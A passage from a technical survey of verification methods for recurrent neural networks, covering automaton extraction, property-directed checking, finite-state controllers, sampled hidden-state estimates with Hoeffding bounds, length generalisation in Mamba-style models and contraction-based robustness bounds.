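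If the learned automaton accepts any string, the property is certainly false, because L* creates an accepting state only after a query has found a real violation. If the automaton accepts nothing and passes the random test, the probability of a violation is at most ε, with confidence 1 − δ. In that case the method has done little more than test random strings, because until L* finds a violation, it proposes an automaton that rejects everything, and the equivalence test tests this automaton by looking for violations at random.

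The direct method can still be better than extracting an automaton first, as it was for a network that modelled a car's cruise control software. The property required an acceleration before the first braking and between any two brakings. At the loosest settings, four out of five attempts to extract an automaton finished within 200 seconds, and three of those automata violated the property. But the network rejected all the counterexamples, so none of them was real, and two million further random strings per automaton produced no real ones either. The direct method found no violation in any run and took a few thousandths of a second at the same settings.

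In another test, Mayr and colleagues trained a network on the behaviour of an online shop and deliberately included faulty sequences. Using the method, they found that the network allowed a customer to open a session, list the products and buy an empty basket. The automaton also showed that listing the products in an open session always made a violation possible. The network had scored 100% on 16,000 test sequences because those sequences contained the same faults.

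### Letting the property guide the search

Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of recurrent neural networks via property-directed verification of surrogate models*, keep the property as an automaton of its own and use it to decide which automaton for the network is worth refining. Their procedure repeats these steps:

1. L* proposes an automaton for the network.
2. A model checker, a program that explores all of an automaton's states, looks for a string that this automaton accepts and the property forbids.
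3. If there is such a string, the procedure runs the network on it. If the network accepts it too, the violation is real and the procedure stops. Otherwise the string is spurious, and L* uses it to correct the automaton.
4. If there is no such string, the procedure tests random strings to see whether the network accepts anything that the automaton rejects. Any such string goes back to L*. If none turns up, the procedure reports that the property holds.

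For the network that should accept only strings with an even number of 1s, L*'s first automaton satisfies the property. Random testing then finds a string with three or more 1s that the network accepts and the automaton rejects. After L* corrects the automaton, the model checker returns 111 as a counterexample. The network also accepts 111, so it does violate the property.

Every reported violation is therefore real. A report that the property holds gives the same statistical guarantee as in Mayr and Yovine's work. The network may still accept strings that the property forbids, but with confidence 1 − γ their total probability is below ε. The test looks only for strings that the network accepts and the automaton rejects, because a string that the network rejects cannot violate the property.

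Khmelnitsky and colleagues compared this procedure with plain random testing and with extracting a full automaton before checking it. They generated 30 random automata with up to 30 states over five letters, trained an LSTM network to imitate each one, and kept only networks with a training accuracy above 95%. They made 138 properties by turning some rejecting states of the original automata into accepting ones. A network that had learned its language perfectly would satisfy all of them. They set ε and γ to 0.0005 and limited each run to ten minutes.

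| Method | Average time | Violations found | Average length of violation | Queries to the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 92 s | 122 | 111 | 286,063 |
| Extract, then check | 444 s | 30 | 7 | 3,701,916 |
| Property-directed | 21 s | 109 | 11 | 28,318 |

The property-directed method used a tenth as many queries as random testing and found much shorter violations, which are easier to understand. Its final automata had 26 states on average, compared with 319 for full extraction. But it missed at least 13 violations that random testing found. These misses are consistent with the guarantee, which allows rare violations.

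The difference in time is partly due to the choice of formula. Khmelnitsky and colleagues require ln(2/γ)/(2ε²) strings for random testing, or about 16.6 million. Testing that many would take about an hour and a half at the average speed in the table, so the 16 runs that found no violation probably all hit the ten-minute limit. If so, those runs account for three quarters of the average time. A random test that stops at the first violation needs only ln(1/γ)/ε strings for the same guarantee, about 15,200, which would take five seconds to test. It might have missed more of the 122 violations, but it would have been faster than the property-directed method.

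Loops in the extracted automaton can also show how an error continues in longer strings. One violation was abcee, and the letters abce formed a loop in the automaton. Khmelnitsky and colleagues repeated the loop up to 100 times, and the network wrongly accepted every resulting string. For 81 of the 109 violations, they found a loop that gave more than 20 further violations in 100 repetitions. A developer can learn more about the fault from such a pattern than from a single random string of 111 letters. Repeating a loop 100 times is still a test, so it does not prove that the error continues forever.

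They also trained seven networks to recognise chains of contact between people, using data from schools, workplaces and a hospital. The networks had an average test accuracy of about 99%, but the property-directed method found a violation in each one in 0.41 seconds on average. Every violation consisted of just two people, while the valid chains in training had between 5 and 15. So the networks had failed to generalise to shorter sequences, which measuring accuracy on longer ones could not show.

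The way the random test draws its strings greatly affects how many violations it finds. In a separate comparison, drawing them from the current automaton found 109 violations, drawing them symbol by symbol found 94, and a search guided by the network's scores found 30. However, the error bound applies only to the distribution the test uses. If the strings come from the current automaton, that distribution changes with every correction and may differ greatly from that of the inputs the network will receive.

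The choice of distribution matters even more for robustness. Khmelnitsky and colleagues call a network robust around a given string if a random draw from all possible strings has a probability below ε of being an adversarial example near it, with ε = 0.01 in these experiments. For a string of 50 symbols over two equally likely letters, the strings within five substitutions have a combined probability of at most about two in a billion, so every network meets this definition, even one that misclassifies the entire neighbourhood. For a useful guarantee, the test strings have to come from the neighbourhood itself, as they do for the two random-testing methods in the robustness experiments. The property-directed method was faster than both on two simple languages, averaging 15.7 seconds against 24.0 and 32.5.

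### Replacing a recurrent policy with a finite controller

The gap between the surrogate and the network doesn't matter if the developer uses the surrogate instead. Carr, Jansen and Topcu (2020), in *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints*, do this for agents that must act on incomplete information. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) models such a problem with a finite set of states, known probabilities for each action's outcomes, and observations that may be the same in different states.

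A finite-state controller works like an automaton that also chooses actions. In each memory node, the current observation determines the probability of each action, and the observation and action together determine the next node. In one example, an agent sees the same colour in three different states and has to reach a goal with probability at least 0.9. A controller with two memory nodes can do this by alternating between going up and going down.

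To extract a controller from a recurrent policy, Carr and colleagues insert a small bottleneck that compresses the network's hidden state into a code of B numbers, each −1, 0 or 1. They run the modified network on the POMDP and record how the code changes. Each code that occurs becomes a memory node in the controller. The POMDP and the controller together form a Markov chain, a system whose next state depends only on its current one. A model checker can compute the probability that this chain satisfies the specification, even if the specification has no time limit.

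The computation needed depends on the size of the bottleneck, not the size of the original hidden state. A bottleneck of three numbers allows up to 27 memory nodes, while ten allow up to 59,049. Combining the larger automaton with a model of 1,000 states could then produce a system with about 59 million states. In practice the system is often smaller because many codes never occur. But each further bit that a policy has to remember doubles the number of nodes, as with the invariant regions for stored bits.

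If the controller fails the check, either the bottleneck is too small or the network needs more training. Carr and colleagues decide which by measuring how random the controller's choices are in critical states. They are inconsistent about the rule: when the choices are very random, they prescribe more training in the introduction but a larger bottleneck in the outline of the method. They report results within 2% of the best benchmark values and say that their method scales up to a thousand times better than well-known POMDP solvers. In an earlier version, *Counterexample-Guided Strategy Improvement for POMDPs Using Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019), the controller's memory had to be designed by hand for each application rather than taken from the network.

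The proof applies to the extracted controller. The original network may act differently whenever compression has merged two hidden states that the network treats differently, so a developer who keeps using the network has no proof and can only estimate its behaviour from sample runs. The proof also depends on the model's probabilities being correct. *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the search for such controllers to hidden-model problems, in which the agent does not know which of several possible models describes its environment.

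## Estimating how often a recurrent policy misbehaves

A developer who keeps a recurrent policy, instead of replacing it with a finite-state controller, can still estimate how often it misbehaves. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari and Marchesini, 2026) presents RNN-ProVe, a tool that does this for networks trained by reinforcement learning. For a given situation, the tool estimates what share of the network's possible hidden states would produce a wrong action, with a margin of error and a confidence level.

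### One observation, many possible memories

Suppose an agent in a maze sees an obstacle directly ahead. Whether its recurrent policy moves forward depends on this observation and on the hidden state, which depends on how the agent got there. Marzari and Marchesini fix the agent's position and the observation o, then ask which hidden states h lead the policy to choose the wrong action.

With o fixed, the action depends only on h, so the query covers a single step. The history still matters because h must be feasible, meaning that some run ending at this position leaves the network in that hidden state. A wrong action from an infeasible hidden state is a spurious counterexample. The snapshot network limits the hidden state with a bound that a verifier has proved, whereas RNN-ProVe learns from recorded runs which hidden states are feasible.

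### How intervals admit impossible histories

Marzari and Marchesini illustrate interval bounds with the toy network h_t = ReLU(h_{t-1} + x_t). The inputs are 1 and 2, and each may change by up to 1, so x_1 lies between 0 and 2 and x_2 between 1 and 3. The state therefore lies between 0 and 2 after the first step and between 1 and 5 after the second. Since the lower bound after the second step is 1, the final output is proved to stay positive, which is the property being verified.

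The intervals cause no false alarm here, because the network can reach every value from 1 to 5. False alarms can arise when a network stores more than one number. Suppose a second memory unit keeps a copy of h_1. Separate intervals then allow h_1 = 2 together with h_2 = 1, which is impossible because h_2 is h_1 plus an input of at least 1. On a graph, the intervals form a rectangle with an area of 8, but the possible pairs fill only half of it. A policy that acts wrongly exactly when h_2 − h_1 is below 1 would never act wrongly in a real run, but a quarter of the rectangle would count as violations.

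In interval arithmetic, this is called the dependency problem. *Effective inclusion methods for verification of ReLU neural networks* describes the same effect in a small feed-forward network and notes that it can become severe as the number of layers grows. In *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026), Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini argue that standard methods for recurrent policies are prone to such false alarms because they have no test for whether a hidden state is feasible.

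### Why the exact share is hard to compute

Even with a perfect test of feasibility, counting all the violating inputs of a ReLU network would be hard. It is harder than finding one, which is NP-complete. The class #P (pronounced "sharp P") contains the counting versions of problems in NP, such as counting the true-or-false assignments that satisfy a list of clauses. A problem is #P-hard if a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem in #P.

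Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) prove in *The #DNN-Verification Problem* that counting the violating inputs of a feed-forward network is #P-hard. They encode a 3SAT problem as a network in which each solution corresponds to exactly one violating input, so counting the violations also counts the solutions. Marzari and Marchesini extend the result to recurrent networks by taking a single time step, fixing the observation and treating the hidden state as the input. This leaves a feed-forward network, so measuring the volume of its bad hidden states is also #P-hard.

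(A single point has no volume, so the encoding has to surround each solution with a small region of fixed size. If each region is a cube with sides of 0.1 and there are n variables, dividing the total volume by 0.1^n gives the number of solutions.)

Computing the exact volume is what's hard. Sampling can easily estimate a share to within one percentage point, because that doesn't require distinguishing a tiny share from zero. If only one of the roughly 10^15 possible assignments to 50 binary variables is a solution, no practical random sample would find it.

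### Learning which hidden states are feasible

RNN-ProVe works in four steps:

1. While the agent explores during training, record its position and hidden state at each step.
2. Train a classifier, itself a small neural network, to predict whether a given hidden state is feasible at a given position.
3. Draw random vectors from the whole range of hidden states and keep those that the classifier accepts for the position in question.
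4. Run the policy once on each accepted vector, together with the fixed observation, and count the wrong actions.

The estimate is the number of wrong actions divided by the number of accepted vectors. Each check runs the network for a single step, and a graphics processor can run many checks at once.

### The guarantee and its price in samples

The margin of error comes from Hoeffding's inequality. For n independent samples that are each either a violation or not, the probability that the observed share is wrong by ε or more is at most 2e^(−2nε²). Keeping this probability below δ requires

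n ≥ ln(2/δ)/(2ε²)

For ε = δ = 0.01, this gives 26,492 samples, which is enough to estimate any proportion to within one percentage point with 99% confidence, whatever the size of the network.

RNN-ProVe needs more because the classifier can also be wrong. Let ê be its error rate on M examples held back from its training, and let N be the number of accepted vectors. Marzari and Marchesini divide the total margin and the total risk into parts:

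ε = ê + ε_clf + ε_ver

δ = δ_clf + δ_ver

Here ε_clf allows for chance in measuring the classifier's error rate, and ε_ver allows for chance in counting violations. Their theorem states that the estimate is within ε of the true share with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that

M ≥ ln(2/δ_clf)/(2ε_clf²)

N ≥ ln(2/δ_ver)/(2ε_ver²)

In their example, the margin is five percentage points, the confidence is 99.9%, and the classifier is wrong 1% of the time. Splitting the remaining four points equally requires about 10,400 held-out examples and the same number of accepted vectors. For ε = δ = 0.01, an equal split requires about 120,000 of each, even with a perfect classifier. That total is nine times the generic figure. If the classifier is wrong 1% of the time, no number of samples is enough, because its error rate already equals the margin.

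### Grid navigation and box pushing

Marzari and Marchesini tested RNN-ProVe on two kinds of task. In the navigation task, an agent crosses a grid from the top-left corner to the bottom-right. Obstacles fill about a fifth of the cells, and the agent sees only the cells next to it. An action is wrong if it leads to a collision. In the box-pushing task, two agents must push a large box together, and each sees only the cell in front of it. A violation occurs if either agent fails to push when both are in position.

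All the policies use GRU layers, and Marzari and Marchesini trained ten policies per task. For navigation, they compared RNN-ProVe with two alternatives. One skips the classifier and counts every random vector. The other adapts *POPQORN* (2019), a method that propagates bounds through recurrent networks, to compute the share without sampling. It uses the same classifier as RNN-ProVe. These are the results for the largest samples, with 99% confidence:

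| Task | GRU units | Without classifier | RNN-ProVe | Bound propagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, 4 × 4 | 4 | 23.87% | 1.42% ± 1.00, 0.03 s | 1.43%, 216 s |
| Navigation, 8 × 8 | 8 | 21.24% | 13.37% ± 1.05, 0.02 s | 13.01%, 1,051 s |
| Navigation, 16 × 16 | 12 | 4.94% | 0.79% ± 2.61, 0.02 s | No result in 45 minutes |
| Box pushing, 10 × 10 | 16 | – | 1.18% ± 1.76, 0.02 s | – |
| Box pushing, 20 × 20 | 32 | – | 1.73% ± 2.12, 0.05 s | – |

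On the smallest grid, leaving out the classifier makes the estimate about 17 times as high, because the policy behaves badly on hidden states that no run produces. On this grid, Marzari and Marchesini could also replace the classifier with an exact test of feasibility, and bound propagation then gave 1.44%, almost the same as with the classifier. On the 8 × 8 grid, the two methods agree closely, but this confirms only the sampling, since both use the same classifier. There is no independent check for the larger tasks.

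The 8 × 8 result is the most useful for a developer. These policies earned high rewards in training but chose a wrong action from about one in eight accepted hidden states. The violations were concentrated at certain positions near obstacles, which shows where more training might help.

The run times cover only the sampling and the checks, not the training of the classifier. In the box-pushing results, the number of accepted vectors only doubles when the reported number of random vectors rises from 100,000 to a million, so one of these counts is probably a misprint. The printed margins match the numbers of accepted vectors.

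### What the classifier's own errors do

The theorem adds the classifier's error rate to the margin, but a 1% error rate can shift the estimate by more than one point because the estimate is a share of the accepted vectors, which are a minority. Suppose the classifier judges 1,000 vectors, gets ten wrong and accepts 100. If all ten mistakes are among the accepted vectors, 10% of those vectors are infeasible.

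On the 16 × 16 grid, the classifier has an error rate of 1.64% and accepts 12.7% of the random vectors. In the worst case, every error is a feasible hidden state that the classifier rejects, and the policy acts wrongly on all of them. The true share of violations would then be about 12% instead of 0.79%, far outside the margin of 2.61 points. A valid guarantee has to cover this case, even though it is extreme. On the two smaller grids, the measured error rates are so low that the same calculation shifts the estimate by only about 0.2 points.

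The calculation also assumes that the classifier makes errors as often on random vectors as on the held-out examples. If the held-out examples are easier to classify, its error rate on random vectors could be much higher.

A further problem is that the feasible hidden states have no volume. The grids have finitely many observations, so every possible history is a finite list of symbols, and each history produces one hidden state. The feasible states are therefore separate points. Since the classifier accepts more than a tenth of all random vectors, nearly all of the accepted ones must lie near or between feasible states, not exactly on them. The percentages describe a region around the feasible states, and that region is a good substitute for them only if the policy acts the same way on neighbouring vectors.

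A simpler method would replay recorded histories through the trained network and count the wrong actions. Every sampled hidden state would be feasible because the network had reached it, so no classifier would be needed. Marzari and Marchesini's comparisons do not include this method.

### Whether training runs resemble real ones

Marzari and Marchesini collect hidden states during training because an exploring agent makes many detours and mistakes, which gives broad coverage. They acknowledge that the results depend on this coverage, but the margin ε does not account for it. If no training run lasted more than 100 steps, none of the held-out examples come from longer runs either, so the measured error rate does not show how well the classifier works on a 500-step run.

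Training also changes the network's weights, so the same history can produce a different hidden state after an update. Hidden states recorded early in training may therefore be infeasible for the finished policy. Replaying the recorded observations through the final network would correct this.

Even with perfect coverage, the estimate does not measure how often the agent fails, because RNN-ProVe gives equal weight to equal volumes of hidden states, while a real agent reaches some of them far more often than others. If every move succeeds and the policy always takes its highest-rated action, an agent that starts in the same corner follows the same path every time, so it collides on every run or on none, whatever share of hidden states is bad. The percentages are better read as Marzari and Marchesini present them, as an indicator of how well the policy copes with unusual histories, such as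 those caused by noise.

The same gap between test and use affects other statistical methods. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) predicts how risks grow as a language model answers more queries, but does not cover changes in the kind of queries the model receives.

### A small share and a rare disaster

Marzari and Marchesini describe the violation rates for the 16 × 16 grid as below 1%, but that is an estimate, and the margin allows a true rate of up to 3.4%. Even a rate of 0.79% could be serious. If each of 100 decisions had an independent 0.79% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one wrong decision would be about 55%.

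Hoeffding's inequality is also inefficient for very small shares, because a margin ten times smaller requires 100 times as many samples. As with extracted automata, a test that finds no violations needs far fewer samples. For example, 459 samples without a violation show with 99% confidence that the share is below 1%.

Real applications demand much lower failure rates. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) cites a threshold of one failure in a billion flight hours for aircraft. Showing a rate this low with 99% confidence would take about 4.6 billion failure-free samples, or more than 10^18 samples using Hoeffding's inequality.

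Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) show in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* that rare failures are a practical problem. They trained a simulated humanoid to stand, and after 300,000 training episodes it fell in about one episode in 110,000. Random testing would need more than 300,000 further episodes for a 95% chance of seeing a fall. If bad hidden states were equally rare, a sample of 127,000, the size RNN-ProVe used on the navigation grids, would contain none about 31% of the time.

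A rare failure can also be absent from every test and still be almost certain in use. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) states that this happens when the probability of the failure times the number of tests is far below 1, but the probability times the number of real uses is around 1 or more. If the probability is one in a million, 10,000 tests have about a 1% chance of revealing the failure, but ten million uses would produce about ten failures.

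One remedy is importance sampling, which tests suspicious cases more often and gives each failure found there less weight, so the estimate stays correct on average. Uesato and colleagues trained a predictor of suspicious starting positions on earlier, weaker versions of the agent, which fell more often. In the median case, their search found a fall after 33 episodes instead of 110,000. Estimating the failure rate to within a factor of three took 15,000 episodes instead of 510,000. The search works less well if the finished agent fails in ways the earlier versions did not. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator of this kind with guarantees for a finite number of samples. The same approach could direct RNN-ProVe towards hidden states close to a change of action.

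### The case against insisting on proof

Marzari and Marchesini argue for estimates mainly because worst-case proofs are often uninformative for recurrent policies. An analysis that includes infeasible hidden states may report violations that cannot happen, and an exact analysis may not finish. Even a correct SAT answer would not distinguish a policy that fails on 1% of hidden states from one that fails on 13%. As Marzari, Corsi and colleagues pointed out in 2023, a developer can use violation rates to choose between models or to guide further training, even when every model has some violations.

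He and colleagues make a related argument for robots and self-driving cars. They think proofs covering every possible scenario are impractical in such complex environments, and propose proving instead that overall risk is below an agreed threshold. Their definition of risk weights each scenario by how often it occurs in the real world, and RNN-ProVe would need the same kind of weighting before its percentages could be compared with such a threshold.

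The experiments are also weaker evidence against proofs than Marzari and Marchesini suggest. They tested one method based on bound propagation, but not polytopes or hybrid zonotopes, which track how hidden values depend on one another. For small problems, they recommend listing the feasible histories directly. An agent with four possible moves has at most 4^10 sequences of ten moves, or about a million, which is roughly the number of random vectors that RNN-ProVe draws. Running the policy on all these sequences would give an exact answer for runs of that length, without a classifier.

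## What each guarantee says about unseen inputs and longer sequences

All the methods described so far can end in a positive result, but those results cover different inputs and different lengths.

| Method | Inputs covered | Lengths covered | Certainty | Applies to | What "unknown" means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrolling with an exact solver | Every sequence in the allowed set | Up to the horizon | Absolute | The network | The solver ran out of time or memory |
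| Snapshot network | Every sequence that meets the same limits at each step | Up to the horizon, or all if the invariant needs no time limit | Absolute | The network | The property is false or the invariant is too loose |
| Propagated sets | Every sequence in the allowed set | Up to the horizon, or all if the sets stop growing | Absolute | The network | The computed set is too large, or time ran out |
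| Invariant search for controllers | Every run from the allowed starting states | All | Absolute | The network and a model of its environment | The search found no invariant within its limits |
| Contraction with a finite window | Every sequence with inputs in a fixed range | All | Absolute | The network | The property is false or its margin is too small for that window |
| Extracted automaton | Random strings from the source used for testing | Mostly lengths common in that source | Probabilistic | The automaton, and the network up to an error rate | The automaton reached its size limit before passing the test |
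| Extracted controller | Every run, weighted by the model's probabilities | All | An exact probability | The extracted controller only | The controller needs more memory or the policy more training |
| Sampled hidden states | Hidden states that a classifier accepts in one situation | One step | Probabilistic | The network | Does not arise, as the result is an estimate with a margin |

### "For every" and "with probability at least"

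Unrolling a network for five steps can prove that the output is acceptable for every sequence of five allowed inputs. An unbounded guarantee says that, for every length T, the output is acceptable for every sequence of T allowed inputs. Successful checks at particular lengths do not prove this, however many there are.

Proving a separate bound for each horizon is weaker than proving one bound for all horizons. In the toy network, the state is bounded by three times the horizon, but no single bound holds for every horizon. A tool can therefore succeed at 5, 20 and 180 steps, with a different bound each time, and still be unable to prove anything about unlimited runs.

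The guarantee for an extracted automaton is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the random test approves only an automaton that disagrees with the network on at most a fraction ε of strings drawn from the same source as the test strings. Neither δ nor ε is the probability of an error on a string that someone has chosen, so an attacker can search for the strings on which the automaton and the network disagree. An absolute proof rules out every violation within its limits, even when an attacker chooses the input.

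### From certified points to a population

A local robustness proof covers infinitely many inputs, but they all lie in an extremely small region around one point. For a sequence of 20 steps with 40 numbers each, where every number can lie between 0 and 1, a tolerance of 0.01 gives a box with sides of 0.02 in 800 dimensions, which fills about 10^−1359 of the space. A new sequence will practically never fall inside a box around an old one, so even thousands of proofs cover almost none of the inputs the network will receive.

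Drawing conclusions about new recordings from these proofs requires a statistical argument. Suppose a developer draws 25 points at random and a verifier certifies all of them. If the verifier could certify a share p of all points from that source, the chance of 25 successes would be p^25, which is 5% when p is about 0.887. So, with 95% confidence, the verifier could certify at least 88.7% of points drawn in the same way. If it fails on some of the 25 points, the binomial distribution gives a similar bound.

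| Result on randomly drawn points | Share of the population, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 25 of 25 certified | At least 88.7% |
| 23 of 25 certified | At least 76.9% |
| 90 of 100 certified | At least 83.6% |
| 100 of 100 certified | At least 97.0% |
| 299 of 299 certified | At least 99.0% |

The claim covers only the population from which the points were drawn. Jacoby and colleagues appear to have used random vectors, so 25 successes would support a claim about other vectors of that kind but not about speech. The points also have to be independent. RnnVerify proved all 475 queries for its smallest network, but those queries reuse the same 25 vectors at 19 horizons. The sample size is therefore 25, and the 99.4% that the formula gives for 475 is not justified.

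Choosing a network after seeing the results also weakens the claim. If a developer tests six networks and reports the best, each bound can have at most a 5%/6 risk of error to keep the total risk at 5%, and 25 successes then show only that the success rate is at least 82.6%.

A certified answer can still be wrong, because a network can give the same wrong label throughout a box. One remedy is to draw labelled recordings and count a success only when the network gives the right label and the verifier proves that the label cannot change. The same formula then gives a lower bound on the share of recordings that meet both conditions. The share that is actually robust may be higher, because the bound includes only what the verifier can prove.

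### Getting from a horizon to every length

Unrolling and step-by-step propagation give guarantees that end at a horizon. Invariants and contraction can cover every length. A developer with a proof for 20 steps needs something extra to extend it, and what that is depends on the method:

- With unrolling, the missing part is a bound on how long an input can matter. A contraction factor provides one, and a fixed number of copies is then enough.
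- With propagated sets, the analysis needs a region that contains its own image after one more step.
- With a snapshot network, both queries have to stay UNSAT after the developer removes the upper limit on t. RnnVerify's straight-line bounds seldom allow this, because they usually keep rising.
- With an extracted automaton, the loops already cover strings of every length, but no general test can confirm that the network agrees with them.
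- With sampled hidden states, the recorded runs would have to include longer ones, and even then the result would extend only to lengths similar to those recorded.

No extension exists for a property that fails beyond the horizon, as the toy network's limit of 16 does.

### Why language models fail on longer text

Experiments on length generalisation ask a different question from verification. They measure whether a trained model still performs well, on average, on sequences longer than those in training. Most recent experiments concern state-space models, a family of recurrent networks used for language. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, write the central computation as

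h_t = A_t h_{t−1} + B_t x_t

y_t = C_tᵀ h_t

The new state is linear in the old one. Mamba, the best-known recent design, computes A_t, B_t and C_t from the current input, so what it keeps depends on that input. Older designs use the same matrices at every step.

Buitrago Ruiz and Gu measure perplexity at each position in a text, where lower values mean better predictions of the next token (a word or part of a word). They count a model as generalising to a longer length if its perplexity at later positions never rises above the best value it reached within the training length. Several models fail this test, including the official Mamba-2 models, which were trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens and predict much worse beyond that length.

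Training on longer sequences helps a model generalise to sequences beyond its training length, and larger models need longer training sequences. More training on short sequences makes this generalisation worse. A Mamba-2 model with 85 million parameters, trained on sequences of 1,024 tokens, began to fail on longer ones only after training on more than 7.5 times as much data as standard scaling laws recommend.

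To see what goes wrong, Buitrago Ruiz and Gu compare a model's prediction after the full text with its prediction after only the recent part. The two should nearly match if the missing tokens are thousands of positions back. In the models that fail, removing the earliest tokens substantially changes the prediction. The hidden states also change with length. In an official Mamba-2 model with 130 million parameters, their standard deviation is almost twice as large at position 8,192 as at position 2,048.

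The unexplored states hypothesis is that, on long texts, a recurrent model reaches hidden states that it never encountered in training and has not learned to make good predictions from. Training normally starts every sequence from a state of zero, so the model sees only the states that arise within the training length.

They tested it by changing the starting state during a short period of extra training. The table shows the results after 100 steps, about 0.02% of the original training budget.

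| Starting state in the extra training | Effect on longer sequences |
|---|---|
| Random noise with a fixed spread | Slight improvement at 370 million parameters, failure at 780 million and 1.3 billion |
| Random noise matched to the mean and variance of real final states | Large improvement at 370 and 780 million, failure at 1.3 billion |
| The final state from an unrelated sequence | Success at all sizes, up to 32,000 tokens |
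| The final state from the previous part of the same text | Success at all sizes, up to 32,000 tokens |

With 500 steps, models trained on sequences of about 2,000 tokens generalised to 128,000. Starting from the final state of an unrelated sequence works as well as starting from the final state of the preceding text, so training requires realistic starting states but not long texts. Independent noise is apparently not realistic enough for the largest model.

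The evidence fits the hypothesis well but doesn't show how the remedy works. After training with passed-on states, the hidden states stop changing much beyond position 2,048. The model may have learned to handle more states or to avoid drifting into new ones. Good perplexity also doesn't guarantee success on every task. On a copying task with training sequences of 50 to 100 tokens and test sequences of 300, starting from passed-on states raised character accuracy from 27% to only 47%.

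### What a bound on hidden states would add

Even if unfamiliar states cause the failures, a proof that bounds the size of the states is not enough to ensure generalisation. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu found that models with the remedy for these failures have larger states at almost every position than the original models, and still generalise. Generalisation depends on whether the model has learned to predict well from those states.

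A stronger proof would show that no new states appear after the training length, as when a reachable set stops growing. This would still leave a gap, because a reachable set shows which states are possible but not how often they occur. Suppose a counter starts at 0 and moves up or down by 1 with equal probability, staying put if the move would take it outside the range 0 to 10. All 11 states are possible by step 10, so the reachable set then stops growing. If training sequences have ten steps, only about one in 1,024 reaches 10, but in very long sequences the counter is at 10 about one eleventh of the time. A model that handles this state badly would do well in training and much worse on very long sequences, even though no new states appear.

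Contraction can close this gap for some networks. If the finite window is no longer than the training sequences, the output at any later step is close to what the network would compute from the inputs in that window alone. A developer can measure the error on random stretches of that length taken from the middle of long recordings. If the source of the inputs does not change over time, the average error at step one million will be about the same, apart from the small, known effect of cutting off the earlier inputs. This gives the developer a statistical estimate of accuracy that holds at every length, using test sequences no longer than the window.

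A network that forgets old inputs cannot do tasks that depend on them. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu make the related point that a model using only a sliding window would cope with long texts but fail at tasks that connect distant tokens. Their models can do some of these tasks. After fine-tuning on sequences of 2,048 tokens with matched noise, a model with 780 million parameters found a five-digit passkey in texts of 256,000 tokens every time, which a network that forgets everything after 2,048 tokens could not do.

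A proof could also cover rare cases that are hard to see in average perplexity, but only for behaviour that someone can state as a condition on the output. For example, the condition could be that the network never labels a given message as harmless after any small change to it, but "predicts the next word well" is not such a condition.

### Bounds for linear state-space models

When the matrices stay fixed and no activation function intervenes, an unbounded robustness proof is fairly easy. Thapliyal (2026), in *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models*, gives one for a small classifier of toxic comments:

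x_t = Ax_{t−1} + Bu_t

s_t = Cx_t + Du_t

Here u_t is the current input and x_t is the hidden state. The classifier labels a comment toxic if the final score s is positive. Suppose an attacker can change each input number by at most δ. Let ‖A‖ be the largest row sum of absolute weights in A. If ‖A‖ is below 1, no number in the state can move by more than

δ‖B‖/(1 − ‖A‖)

at any length. This is the constant bound for contracting networks again, applied to changes in the state. Thapliyal added a penalty in training that pushes ‖A‖ below 1, then measured the share of correctly classified comments whose label provably cannot change.

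| Allowed change δ | Certified with the penalty (‖A‖ = 0.999) | Certified without it (‖A‖ = 1.091) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 59.2% | 41.0% |
| 0.0005 | 36.9% | 9.7% |
| 0.001 | 25.7% | 0.3% |
| 0.002 | 12.7% | 0% |

These queries use the true labels, unlike the speaker-recognition queries, so any certified comment in the table is also classified correctly. However, the smallest change is less than a typical typing error would make to the word's representation. The comments also had at most 64 tokens. With ‖A‖ at 0.999, the formula's limit for unlimited length is about 16 times its value at 64 steps. The actual intervals may settle sooner, as Thapliyal's plots suggest, but a bound that holds for every length can still be too wide to certify much.

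The condition is sufficient but not necessary, although Thapliyal also states that it is necessary and that certification is impossible without it. The pair of units that failed the spectral-norm test provides a counterexample once the ReLUs are removed: a_t = 0.5a_{t−1} + 2b_{t−1} + x_t and b_t = 0.5b_{t−1} + y_t. The largest row sum is 2.5, yet changes of δ in the inputs never move b by more than 2δ or a by more than 10δ, however long the sequence. A developer whose model fails the condition should therefore try a less crude test.

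Thapliyal proves the result only for linear models with fixed matrices and notes that extending it to models with gates or selection would require approximations.

### A bound for Mamba at every length

Hosseini and colleagues mention that their framework for verifying agents could include Mamba, but their experiments do not. There appears to be no published attempt to run a snapshot query, star sets or an invariant search on a complete Mamba model. The closest result is a hand-derived invariant from Humphries and Midgley (2026), in *A Log-Timescale Perturbation Bound for Selective State Space Models*. They start with a single number in Mamba's hidden state, whose update they write as

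h_t = a_t h_{t−1} + (1 − a_t)c_t

The model computes a_t and c_t from the input, and a_t lies between 0 and 1. As in a GRU, the new state is a weighted average of the old state and c_t. If c_t always lies between −M and M and the state starts in that range, the state stays there forever. Such an M exists because each block first normalises its input, which limits every value computed from it.

This invariant does not need contraction by a fixed factor. Depending on the input, the weight a_t can be so close to 1 that the old state hardly fades. But the weight on c_t falls by the same amount that a_t rises, so the state stays in the range.

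Humphries and Midgley use the same idea to compare two runs with slightly different inputs. The weight depends on a timescale Δ_t through a_t = e^(−λΔ_t), where λ is a fixed positive number. Suppose the timescales of the two runs differ by at most a factor e^ρ at each step, and their values of c_t by at most η. Then two runs that start from the same state within the range never differ by more than

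E = η + 2M(e^ρ − 1)

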